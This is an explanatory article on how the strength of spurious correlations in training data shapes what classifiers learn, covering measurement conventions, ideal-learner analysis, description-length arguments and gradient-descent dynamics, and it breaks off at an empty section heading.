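# How the strength of spurious correlations in training data affects what models learn

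## Intended features, shortcuts and how their correlation is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of an animal to a photograph. Engineers usually build one by collecting labeled examples, called the training set, and adjusting a neural network until its outputs match the labels. Usually more than one rule fits the training set. If most of the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, then "grass means cow" fits most of the photographs, and the network may learn that rule instead of, or along with, a rule about the animal. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and they call the link between grass and cows a spurious correlation.

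How much of each rule a network learns depends partly on how often the two rules agree in the training set. They may agree on 60% of the examples, 99%, or all of them. Comparing results across that range requires care with terms and notation, because researchers use "strength" for several different quantities and conflicting symbols for the same quantity.

### A thousand photographs

Cows and camels are the stock example of a shortcut. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) presented it as a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, but it has some basis in fact. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs through a commercial recognition service, which labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence but did not include "cow" in its top five labels for two photographs of cows by the sea. This evidence is anecdotal, but they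 also measured error rates on images from wildlife cameras. A classifier misidentified 19% of the animals at the camera sites in its training set and 41% at new sites in the same region. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced these error rates to 8% and 20%, so the surrounding scenery explains some of the errors, though the gap between old and new sites remained.

A training set might contain 1,000 photographs, 500 of cows and 500 of camels. In these, 475 cows stand on grass and 25 on sand, while 475 camels stand on sand and 25 on grass. The designers want a model that names the animal.

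The *intended feature* (also called the core, invariant or signal feature) is the property of the input that the designers want the model to use, here the animal. The *shortcut* (also called the spurious or bias feature) is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably when the model is in use, here the background. A *counterexample* is a training example on which the shortcut predicts the wrong label. The 50 counterexamples here are 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass. The *strength* of the shortcut, p, is the share of training examples on which it predicts the right label, so p = 950/1,000 = 0.95. With two equally common classes, p = 0.5 means no correlation, p = 1 means full correlation, and values in between mean partial correlation.

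Whether the background is a shortcut depends on what the model is for, which can't be determined from the photographs alone. If the designers had wanted to sort landscapes, grass would be the intended feature and the cow a distraction. Statisticians reserve "spurious" for a correlation with no causal link, but Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found a causal criterion in only 4% of the 287 machine-learning papers they surveyed. The other criteria were whether the correlation would hold on new data (44%), whether it was relevant to the task (36%), whether it was harmful (28%) and whether a person would use it (18%), with some papers using more than one. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) gives a narrower formal definition, in which a spurious feature adds information about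 the label, beyond what the core feature gives, in training but not in use. By that definition the grass would not be spurious, since the animal already determines the label in all 1,000 photographs. Here "shortcut" covers both features that add such information in training and features that don't.

*Ordinary training* takes no account of any of this. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, write it as a search for the model f that minimises

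$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),\,y_i).$$

Here x_i is one of the n training examples, y_i is its label, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the label. Every photograph has the same weight, 1/n. A model that looks only at the background gets 50 of the 1,000 photographs wrong, so it can ignore the animal and still have an error rate of only 5%.

### Three kinds of test set

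Engineers normally hold back a random part of their data and test the model on it. This is a *matched* test, in which the background agrees with the animal as often as it did in training. In a *balanced* test, the background agrees with the animal no more often than chance. In a *reversed* test, the training rates of agreement and disagreement are swapped. Two extreme models score as follows.

| Test set | Background agrees with animal | Model using only the background | Model using only the animal |
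|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Reversed | 5% | 5% | 100% |

Real models fall between the two, and the matched test barely registers where. If a model is right on a share a of the photographs where background and animal agree, and on a share c of the counterexamples, then its accuracy on a test with agreement q is

$$q\,a + (1-q)\,c.$$

If a = 0.99 and c = 0.40, the model scores 96% on the matched test even though it misclassifies most cows on sand. It scores about 70% on the balanced test and 43% on the reversed test.

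As a small demonstration in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on test images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance once the experimenters controlled for position. A network could have passed the first test by using shape, position or even the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

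Papers use "reversed" to mean different things. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, swap the proportions, as in the table, so a model trained at 0.95 is tested at 0.05. Grunenwald and colleagues train on two batches of data, at 0.70 and 0.90 for some of their shortcuts, and test at 0, where every example is a counterexample. The same model, if it relies on the shortcut, will score worse on the second kind of test than on the first.

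*Worst-group accuracy* removes the need to choose proportions for the test set. The tester divides the photographs into the four combinations of animal and background, computes the accuracy in each, and reports the lowest. The background-only model scores 100% on cows on grass and camels on sand and 0% on the other two groups, so its worst-group accuracy is 0% whatever the mix in the test set. The measure is noisy when a group is small. With 25 photographs of camels on grass, a single photograph changes that group's accuracy by four percentage points.

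### Converting between conventions

Statisticians would more often describe the link between background and animal by a correlation coefficient. If we code cow and grass as +1 and camel and sand as −1, the product of the animal and background codes is +1 for a share p of the photographs and −1 for the rest, so its average is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. When classes and backgrounds are balanced, this average equals the correlation coefficient, which is 0.9 in the running example.

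Correlation strength is also commonly measured in log-odds. Among the photographs with grass, 475 show cows and 25 show camels, so the odds of a cow are 19 to 1 and the log-odds are ln(19) = 2.94. Matton and colleagues show that the shortcut adds this quantity to the log-odds of the label, provided that the shortcut and the intended feature are independent within each class.

| p | Counterexamples per 1,000 | Correlation, 2p − 1 | Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) |
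|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 0.90 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.98 | 4.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | infinite |

The scales differ most when p is close to 1. As p rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the correlation coefficient barely changes, but the number of counterexamples falls by 80%. As p rises from 0.99 to 1, the coefficient increases by another 0.02 and the log-odds become infinite.

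Some experimenters instead set a flip rate, the probability that the cue disagrees with the label, so p is one minus the flip rate. Arjovsky and colleagues did this in Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted red or green, though their paper uses the letter p for the flip rate itself. Their two training batches have flip rates of 0.2 and 0.1, so p as defined here is 0.8 and 0.9, or 0.85 when pooled. The test set has a flip rate of 0.9, so p is 0.1. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test set, compared with the 85% and 10% that colour alone would give.

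Not every published percentage can be converted directly to p. One of Grunenwald and colleagues' designs has flip rates of 0.01 and 0.10, but the cue copies a hidden cause of the label rather than the label itself, so p also depends on how often that cause and the label agree. Bell and Wang say that 95% of the blond people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, are women, but calculating p would also require data on people with other hair colours. With ten equally common classes and one cue value for each, no correlation means p = 0.1, not 0.5.

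### Reliability, prevalence and visibility

So far every photograph has had a background. Many cues turn up only now and then. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 photographs have a photographer's stamp, 100 of them red and 100 blue, and that 95 of the red stamps are on cows and 95 of the blue ones on camels. The stamp's *reliability*, the share of stamped photographs with the label it signals, is 0.95, exactly that of the background. Its *prevalence*, the share of photographs that have a stamp at all, is 0.2. A model that follows the stamp and guesses elsewhere is right on

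$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.59$$

of the photographs. The same reliability of 0.95 therefore gives p = 0.95 for one cue and p = 0.59 for the other. A cue can even be always right and still have p close to 0.5, if it is rare enough.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, measured these two quantities separately in a real dataset, calling them productivity and coverage. The task was to pick which of two sentences connects a reason to a claim. The word "not" appeared in just one of the two sentences in 64% of the items, and in 61% of those it was in the right answer. Following "not" and guessing elsewhere would give about 57% accuracy, but "not" was one cue among many. BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 77% on the task, three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao then added a mirror image of each item, so that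 every such cue favoured both answers equally, and BERT's best score dropped to 53%. They describe coverage as the strength of the signal, whereas many other researchers would use "strength" to mean reliability.

"Strength" or "intensity" may also refer to how visible the cue is within a single example. A stamp may fill a corner of the photograph or be too faint for a viewer to notice, with its reliability and prevalence unchanged. The relevant property for a network is *ease of extraction*, meaning how readily the network can compute the feature from the input. Visibility to people is only a rough guide to this, because networks pick up fine-grained patterns almost invisible to the human eye, as Geirhos and colleagues point out. Some of the most informative experiments vary ease of extraction while holding p fixed.

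### What a model uses and what it contains

These quantities all describe the data, while *reliance* describes the trained model. It is how far the model's outputs change when one feature changes and everything else stays fixed. The direct way to measure it is to edit the input, for example by putting the same cow on sand instead of grass. Matton and colleagues do the equivalent with text, changing only the gender of the person in a biography, or only a user's stated opinion of a mathematical solution, and recording how far the model's log-odds shift. They call this shift "shortcut strength" too, so the term can refer to either the data or the model.

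Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used Waterbirds to measure something close to reliance on the background. The dataset combines cut-out birds with backgrounds of water or land, and its standard training set has 240 counterexamples among 4,795 images, which makes p about 0.95. In their version at that strength, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. The same model scored 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, so it could recognise the birds, but the original backgrounds were causing errors.

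*Decodability* is how well a simple classifier, called a probe, can read a feature from a network's internal activations. A feature can be highly decodable even if the network does not use it, because activations can hold information that no later computation draws on (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense with about 80% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Much of that accuracy came from the pretrained word representations that the models started with.

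In a later experiment, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026, *Decodability is Not Causality*) intervened on the activations themselves. They studied a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma 2 model and broke the activations into thousands of features. Removing features that both the probe and the model's answer depended on flipped 13% to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing the same number at random flipped 1%. The experiment covered only one model and one probe, but its result agrees with the earlier one.

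Kirichenko and colleagues found the same separation for an intended feature. They trained networks on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half, with the two fully correlated. Worst-group accuracy was 0% because the networks' predictions followed the digit whenever the two halves conflicted. When the lower object was another digit or an item of clothing, a probe trained on balanced data could still recover it well from the last layer. The probe did less well when the lower object was a car or truck. A network can therefore score 0% on counterexamples even if it has learned the intended feature, because it gives that feature almost no weight.

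### Three cases

What a network should learn from a shortcut depends on p and also on whether the intended feature always predicts the correct label.

In the running example, the animal predicts the label correctly in all 1,000 photographs and the background does so in 950. This is a *clean intended feature with a partial shortcut*. A model that used only the animal would make no errors, and each of the 50 photographs where the background predicts the wrong label is evidence against the background rule. The Waterbirds dataset has the same structure.

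Now suppose that annotators mislabelled a quarter of the photographs. The animal agrees with the label 75% of the time, so this is a *noisy intended feature with a partial shortcut*. Colored MNIST is the standard example. Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately flipped a quarter of the labels, then chose colours that mostly matched the resulting labels. The digit therefore agrees with the label on 75% of the training images, and the colour on 85%. The digit also disagrees with the label on a quarter of the images where the colour does.

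Under *full correlation*, all 500 cows stand on grass and all 500 camels on sand. The training set of stars and moons was also fully correlated. With no counterexamples, the first label could equally well mean "cow" or "grass". More photographs of the same sort would not settle which, since each would fit both meanings.

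## What the training data justify at each strength

A network may rely on the background of a photograph because of its training data, the way it learned from them, or both. One way to tell is to compare it with an ideal statistical learner, which knows exactly how often each label goes with each kind of input in data like the training set. The ideal learner uses this knowledge to make the predictions with the lowest average loss on more data of the same kind, so even it can do badly once the backgrounds change.

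### The log-odds rule

Suppose that cows and camels are equally common but that many of the photographs are blurry, so the look of the animal makes one label more probable without settling it. Let c stand for everything in the photograph that bears on the animal, and s for the background. With equally common classes, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{cow}\mid c,s)}{P(\text{camel}\mid c,s)}=\frac{P(c,s\mid \text{cow})}{P(c,s\mid \text{camel})}.$$

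Now assume that c and s are independent given the label. Among cows, the look of the animal does not vary with the background, and the same is true among camels. The right-hand side then splits into a product:

$$\frac{P(c\mid \text{cow})}{P(c\mid \text{camel})}\times\frac{P(s\mid \text{cow})}{P(s\mid \text{camel})}.$$

The ratio containing c is the odds of a cow based on the animal alone. The ratio containing s is p/(1 − p) on grass and (1 − p)/p on sand. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the ideal log-odds of a cow are the log-odds from the animal, plus ln(p/(1 − p)) on grass or minus the same amount on sand.

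*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves a version of this rule for classes of unequal size. This version subtracts the log-odds of the base rate once, because the separate predictions from the two features both already include it. Matton and colleagues use the same rule when they fine-tune language models at controlled correlation strengths.

Ordinary training aims at the same number. Take a model that sees only the background and gives grass a score g in favour of "cow". The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is ln(1 + e^(−g)) if the animal is a cow and ln(1 + e^g) if it is a camel, so the average loss on grass is

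$$p\ln(1+e^{-g})+(1-p)\ln(1+e^{g}).$$

The slope of this curve is σ(g) − p, where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) converts the score into a probability. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, so σ(g) = p and g = ln(p/(1 − p)). *Complexity Matters* (2024) derives the same expression for a model that has access only to the shortcut.

The table applies the rule to a blurry photograph in which the animal, taken alone, looks 75% likely to be a cow.

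| p | Log-odds the background adds or subtracts | Probability of a cow, on grass | Probability of a cow, on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 98% | 14% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 99.7% | 3% |
| 1 | infinite | 100% | 0% |

At p = 0.95, the ideal learner labels this animal a camel if it stands on sand. It would label the animal a cow only if its appearance alone made a cow more than 95% likely. In general, the evidence from the animal has to be more reliable than p to outweigh the background.

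Adding the log-odds for the stamp to the log-odds for the grass relies on the independence assumption. If a photographer used a green stamp on every picture with green ground, the sum would count the same evidence twice.

### A clean intended feature

In the original 1,000 photographs, the animal always predicts the right label. Its log-odds are infinite, so adding or subtracting the background's 2.94 makes no difference. Counting gives the same answer, since all 475 cows on grass and all 25 cows on sand are labeled "cow". Once we know the animal, the background adds no information. The same holds at p = 0.6 and at p = 0.999, so with a clean intended feature the data justify no weight on the shortcut at any strength below 1.

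Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that in such tasks the best predictor for the training data is also the best predictor for every other mix of shortcut and label. They count Waterbirds and the classification of hair colour in CelebA among these tasks. If a network relies on the background in Waterbirds, it is therefore doing something an ideal learner would not do.

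But the training labels do not rule out such reliance. If the animal and the background are coded as +1 or −1, as before, a model that adds them up with weights w_a and w_b names every animal correctly as long as w_a is larger than the absolute value of w_b. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) use an example of this kind to show that many classifiers can have zero training error while only one ignores the shortcut. More batches of data at other strengths do not narrow the choice, because all of these classifiers have zero error on every batch. A model with weights of 1 and 0.9 would label every training photograph correctly, but it could call a clearly visible camel a cow if the meadow behind it were much greener than any in the training set.

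A clean feature must also be one that the learner can detect reliably. If a network can recognize the animal in only three out of four photographs, the animal is a noisy feature for that network, and the log-odds rule gives the background some weight until the network gets better at recognizing the animal.

### A noisy intended feature

In Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, the training data justify giving weight to the colour shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues randomly flipped some labels, then coloured the images based on the resulting labels rather than the digits. Colour and digit are therefore independent given the label, so the log-odds rule applies exactly. The digit predicts the label correctly on 75% of the training images and contributes ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 to the log-odds, while colour is correct on 85% and contributes ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73.

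Digit and colour point to the same label on 67.5% of the images, and that label is right 94% of the time. On the other 32.5% they disagree, and the colour is right 65% of the time. The best predictor therefore follows the colour on every image and uses the digit only to adjust its confidence, so it is exactly as accurate as colour alone.

The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained in the ordinary way did slightly better than that on both the training data and the test set, where it scored 17%. No rule based on digit and colour can exceed 85% on new data drawn the same way as the training data, so the network must have memorised some training images. It did not use colour more than the ideal learner would, so Colored MNIST is weak evidence that networks rely on shortcuts more than the training data justify. It does show that minimising average error is the wrong goal if the correlation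 between colour and label is going to change. A network that saw the same images in greyscale scored 73.0% on the test set, close to the 75% that the digit allows.

Pooling the data also hides the useful fact that colour is more reliable in one training batch than in the other, while the digit is equally reliable in both. Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimisation, penalises a network for using features whose relation to the label differs between batches. It lowered training accuracy to 70.8% but reached 66.9% on the test set.

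Noisy labels alone do not justify weight on a shortcut. Suppose careless annotators mislabel a quarter of the cow and camel photographs at random, regardless of background. If the background matches the true animal 95% of the time, it matches the label on 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 72.5% of the photographs. The correct weight on the background is still zero, because the background carries no information about which labels are wrong. The log-odds rule would give a weight of ln(0.725/0.275) = 0.97, but the rule fails here because animal and background are no longer independent given the label.

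Ahuja and colleagues draw this distinction between two variants of Colored MNIST. In the original, colour contains information about the label that the digit lacks, and invariant risk minimisation does far better than ordinary training. In the other variant, the digit contains all the available information about the label, and invariant risk minimisation does no better than ordinary training. They think most datasets with human labels resemble the second variant. An exception would be a set of blurry images whose annotators used the background when they could not make out the object, because their mistakes would then correlate with the background.

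The relative noise of the two features also matters for models trained by gradient descent. *Freeze then Train* (2022) analyses a setting in which the label is a noisy function of the intended feature and the shortcut is a noisy function of the label. Ordinary training is guaranteed to learn features good enough for a later classifier to use only if the intended feature is less noisy than the shortcut. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) studies linear models that fit every training example. When the intended feature is noisier than the shortcut, a model that relies on the intended feature has to memorise more of the examples on which the shortcut and label agree.

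### Full correlation

At p = 1 with a clean intended feature, animal and background both predict the label perfectly, so both have infinite log-odds. For a cow on sand, the log-odds rule would subtract infinity from infinity, which is undefined. Any preference between the rules "cow" and "grass" must therefore come from something other than the labels, such as the network's design or earlier training. If the intended feature is noisy, for example because some animals are too blurry to identify, the data favour the background, which still always matches the label.

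The ideal learner described so far knows the true frequencies, but a real learner has only a limited number of examples, which may include no counterexamples even when p is below 1 in the wider population. If one photograph in 1,000 is a counterexample, a random sample of 1,000 will contain none about 37% of the time.

### How much data the harder rule needs

A complicated rule may predict better than a simple one and still not be worth adopting on the strength of 20 examples. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat this as a problem of data compression. Imagine sending the labels of a training set to someone who already has the images. You first send a rule, which takes L bits. Then you send whatever the other person needs to recover the labels. A label to which the rule gives probability q takes log₂(1/q) bits, which is zero if the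 rule was certain and right, and large if the label came as a surprise. For N examples the expected total is

$$L+N h,$$

where h is the average number of bits per label. The minimum description length principle is to prefer the rule with the smallest total.

A shortcut is usually cheap to describe but leaves more surprises, so it wins when N is small. The intended feature wins when

$$N>\frac{L_{\text{intended}}-L_{\text{shortcut}}}{h_{\text{shortcut}}-h_{\text{intended}}},$$

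that is, when the number of examples exceeds the extra cost of the harder rule divided by the bits it saves per example. A clean intended feature leaves no surprises, so its h is zero. For a shortcut of strength p,

$$h_{\text{shortcut}}=p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

Suppose the rule for the animal takes 1,000 more bits than the rule for the background. The figure is invented, but doubling it would double every count below, so the pattern does not depend on it.

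| p | Bits saved per example | Examples needed | Counterexamples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.811 | 1,200 | 308 |
| 0.90 | 0.469 | 2,100 | 213 |
| 0.95 | 0.286 | 3,500 | 175 |
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 12,400 | 124 |
| 0.999 | 0.011 | 87,700 | 88 |
| 1 | 0 | no number suffices | none exist |

The number of examples needed rises steeply with p, but the number of counterexamples needed falls. A more reliable shortcut makes more confident predictions, so each counterexample takes more bits to correct, from 3.3 bits at p = 0.9 to 10 bits at p = 0.999.

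The share and the number of counterexamples are therefore separate quantities, and they can have opposite effects. With a fixed total of 5,000 photographs, a lower p favors the animal rule, which the learner in the illustration would adopt at p = 0.9 but not at p = 0.99. With a fixed number of counterexamples, a higher p favors it. If there are 100 counterexamples in a set of 10,000, the animal rule saves about 810 bits, which is less than the extra bits needed to describe the rule. If there are 100 in a set of 100,000, it saves about 1,140 bits, which is more than enough. Adding 90,000 photographs that all fit the shortcut would therefore make an ideal compressor switch from the shortcut to the animal rule.

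When the intended feature is noisy, more data does not always have this effect. In Colored MNIST, a learner that already uses colour saves only about 0.1 bits per image by also using the digit. If we again assume that using the digit takes 1,000 extra bits, adding it becomes worthwhile after about 10,000 images, but no amount of data makes it worthwhile to drop the colour.

### Testing the theory on coloured digits

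To test this, Marty and colleagues needed a value for L, the length of the shortest possible description of a rule. No general method can compute this length, so they estimated it from learning curves. They trained a network on a small set of examples, measured its loss on the next block, added that block to the training set, and repeated the process with a new network. They estimated L as the total loss above the level that the network eventually reached. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network can learn it from few examples. They estimated L separately for each cue, using data in which they had shuffled all the other cues.

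Their benchmark extends Colored MNIST and keeps its task of telling low digits from high ones. Each image belongs to one of two environments, which link colour to label in opposite ways, so the proportions of the two environments set p for the colour. In some experiments the images also have a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels along the right edge.

In the first scenario, colour indicated the correct label on 75% of the images, the digit always did, and there was no watermark. Marty and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on training sets of many sizes. To measure reliance on each cue, they shuffled one cue at a time among the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. Networks trained on little data relied mainly on colour, and networks trained on more data relied mainly on the digit. The changeover came at about the training set size that the theory predicted.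 Making colour less reliable moved the changeover to a smaller size, as expected.

In the theory, the learner drops colour all at once, but the networks shifted gradually and used both cues around the changeover. Marty and colleagues attribute this difference to their assumption that each candidate rule uses a different set of features, which leaves out mixtures.

Across all their configurations, including those of the second scenario described below, the predicted and observed changeover sizes had a correlation of 0.976. That is impressive, but the prediction is not fully independent of the outcome, because they estimate L by training the same kind of network on one cue at a time. The experiment shows that learning curves for separate cues can forecast which cue the network will rely on when both are present, but not that a measure of simplicity defined without reference to the network could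 do the same. The networks also had just two hidden layers, because the method requires training so many of them. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining would make the intended rule easier to learn, so the changeover would come at a smaller size, but they did not test this.

An earlier study of reading comprehension fits the theory less well. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) also used description length to measure how easy shortcuts are to learn. In RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions from school exams, BERT needed about 520 bits to learn the labels when a telltale word marked the correct answer, and about 4,160 bits when the correct answer was the option sharing the most words with the passage. Shinoda and colleagues then varied the share of counterexamples in training sets of 4,000 questions to find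 the share at which BERT did equally well on counterexamples and on other questions. It was 80% for the telltale word and 90% for the shared words, so the easier shortcut needed fewer counterexamples.

The compression theory implies the opposite, since a simpler shortcut makes the intended rule more complex by comparison. Lovering and colleagues (2021), whom Shinoda and colleagues cite, also found the opposite in an experiment on grammatical tasks. The easier a cue was to extract, the more counterexamples a model needed in training to reach a low error rate on counterexamples. The criteria differ, though. Whether a model scores equally on two groups of questions depends partly on how hard each group is for other reasons, whereas a low error rate on counterexamples does not. Counterexample shares of 80% and 90% are also less extreme than they look. With four options, a rule that carried no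 information would still be right about a quarter of the time, so about 75% of the examples would be counterexamples even if there were no correlation.

### When more data leads away from the intended feature

In the first scenario, more data made the networks more robust, but Marty and colleagues built a second in which more data made them less robust. They used the two environments equally often, so that colour alone did not predict the label (p = 0.5), and flipped 15% of the labels, so that the digit predicted the label correctly on only 85% of the images. They also gave each environment its own set of 50 watermarks.

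A network that memorised all 100 watermarks could identify each image's environment, and therefore which label its colour indicated. Because the colour followed the flipped label, the network could then predict every label correctly. This rule is long, but it saves about 0.6 bits per image compared with using the digit. The theory therefore predicts that a learner will use the digit at moderate N and switch to the watermark and colour at large N.

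The networks' reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate training set sizes, then fell as they learned the watermarks. They switched with less data when the digit was noisier, and the theory implies that they should need more data to switch when the bank of watermarks is larger. A network that had switched would fail in an environment with unfamiliar watermarks, whereas one trained on less data would still rely on the digit.

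The benefit of more data depends on whether the intended feature is clean. If it is, the intended rule is the best one available, and enough data will favour it at any p below 1. If the feature is noisy and some other combination of cues predicts the label better, the data may favour the intended rule only in a middle range of N, or at no N.

### Where trained models depart from the ideal

Puli and colleagues constructed a task with an obvious ideal solution that ordinary training fails to find. Each example is a list of 300 numbers. One is the intended feature, which is +1 or −1 and always equals the label. Another is the shortcut, which is +10 or −10 and has the same sign as the label with probability 0.9. The other 298 are random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut matched the label's sign with probability 0.1.

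The model classified all the training examples correctly but scored below 40% on the test. It was right on about 90% of new examples in which the shortcut and label agreed, but on only about 30% of new counterexamples. More training would not have helped, because the training loss was already around one billionth after 50,000 passes through the data. The model had used the shortcut for most of the training set and had fitted the roughly 100 counterexamples using their noise.

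Many solutions fit the training data perfectly. For a linear model with this loss, gradient descent tends toward the one with the smallest weights that still puts every training example a set distance on the right side of the boundary. Because the shortcut's values are ten times larger, a small weight on it has a large effect. The noise differs in every example, so small weights spread over the 298 noise values can pick out the counterexamples individually. Together these weights can be smaller than the weight the intended feature would need, so gradient descent can favor the shortcut. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens when the shortcut is large enough and counterexamples are both less than a tenth of the data and few compared with the number of noise values. They observed similar reliance on the shortcut in neural networks.

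The proof depends on the total number of examples mainly through a logarithm. So if the number of counterexamples stays fixed, the linear model can keep relying on the shortcut even as the training set grows enormously, while the case for dropping it under ideal compression gets stronger.

Whether the compression theory can explain this result depends on how we measure description length. To a person, "read the second number" is a very short rule, and at p = 0.9 it would save about 469 bits over 1,000 examples. But a linear model needs many examples to find one informative number among 298 noisy ones of similar size, so a description length estimated from its learning curve would be much longer. That estimate might correctly predict which feature the model relies on, but it takes the difficulty of each feature as a measured input. We have to look at the training process itself to explain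 why one feature is harder to learn by gradient descent than another, and what happens to the slower feature once the faster one has reduced the loss.

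## How gradient descent divides learning between two features

Networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. In the plain form, the size of each step is proportional to the slope of the loss, called the gradient. Once a network has used one feature to lower the loss, the slope for other features is usually shallower, so the network learns them more slowly.

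### How much gradient a shortcut leaves

Suppose a hypothetical network starts by giving every photograph a 50% chance of showing a cow, and learns all it can from the background before it learns anything about the animal. Under logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes), each photograph's contribution to the gradient is proportional to the network's error, which is the probability it gives to the wrong label. At the start, this error is 0.5 on every photograph. The animal always matches the label, so every photograph pushes the weight on the animal in the same direction, with an average push of 0.5.

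Once the network has calibrated its background score, it gives probability p to the label that the background signals. Its error is then 1 − p on most photographs and p on the counterexamples. The average push towards the animal rule is

$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p).$$

Dividing this by the starting value of 0.5 gives 4p(1 − p), the share of the gradient that remains for the intended feature.

| p | Gradient left for the intended feature | Steps needed for the same progress |
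|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.80 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.90 | 36% | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 19% | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 4% | 25 |
| 0.999 | 0.4% | 250 |
| 1 | none | no number suffices |

The two terms in the sum are equal, so the counterexamples supply half of the remaining gradient at any strength below 1. At p = 0.99, ten counterexamples contribute as much as the other 990 photographs. At p = 1 there are no counterexamples, and the error on every photograph shrinks towards zero as the background score grows.

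When the intended feature is clean, an ideal learner gives the shortcut no weight at any p below 1. Gradient descent can approach such a solution, but the calculation suggests that how long this takes depends heavily on p.

### Rules made of bits

Qiu, Kuang and Goel derived the same ratio in *Complexity Matters* and ran experiments to see how correlation strength and feature complexity affect learning. Their inputs were strings of bits, each +1 or −1, and they defined both features as functions of the bits. They used bits rather than photographs because nobody can say exactly how much more complex a bird is than a background.

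In the *parity* task, each feature is the product of a chosen set of bits, and the number of bits in the set is its degree. Parity is hard to learn because there is no partial progress. If you know all the bits in the set but one, you still can't guess the product better than chance. In the *staircase* task, each feature is the sign of a sum such as

$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots$$

The first bit alone predicts this sign better than chance, and learning it makes the second bit easier to find. The time to learn a parity grows exponentially with its degree, while for a staircase it grows only polynomially. Qiu and colleagues consider the staircase more like real data because a network can learn it in stages, with simpler terms helping it learn more complex ones. Their other reason is that the loss curves look more like those from real datasets.

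The intended feature always gives the right label. The shortcut uses a separate, usually smaller set of bits and agrees with the label on a fraction p of the examples. Any other bits are noise.

Most of the experiments used a two-layer network with 100 neurons, trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch at each step. Every batch contained only new examples, so the network could not memorise its training data. Qiu and colleagues counted how many epochs of 10,000 examples the network needed for its outputs to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the intended feature on balanced data. Correlation here is twice the accuracy minus one, so 0.95 corresponds to 97.5% accuracy.

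For parity they also calculated the gradient before the first step. They compared the weights on each feature's bits with the weights on the noise bits, and found gaps of size

$$\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left|\xi_{s-1}-\xi_{s+1}\right| \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12\left|\xi_{c-1}-\xi_{c+1}\right|$$

for the shortcut and the intended feature. Here s and c are the degrees of the two features. The symbol ξ_k stands for the correlation between the product of k bits and a majority vote of all n bits. It enters the formula because a neuron with equal weights is active when most of its inputs are positive. For small k, each extra bit reduces ξ_k by a factor of about √n, so the shortcut's gradient is larger by a factor of roughly

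$$(2p-1)\,n^{(c-s)/2}.$$

The strength of the correlation affects this ratio only through the factor 2p − 1, while the difference in degree is an exponent. With 21 bits, a shortcut of degree 4 and an intended feature of degree 10, the exact values of ξ give a ratio of about 20(2p − 1), which is 16 at p = 0.9. In this case, the shortcut has the larger initial gradient whenever p is above about 0.52.

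### Slower learning at high strength

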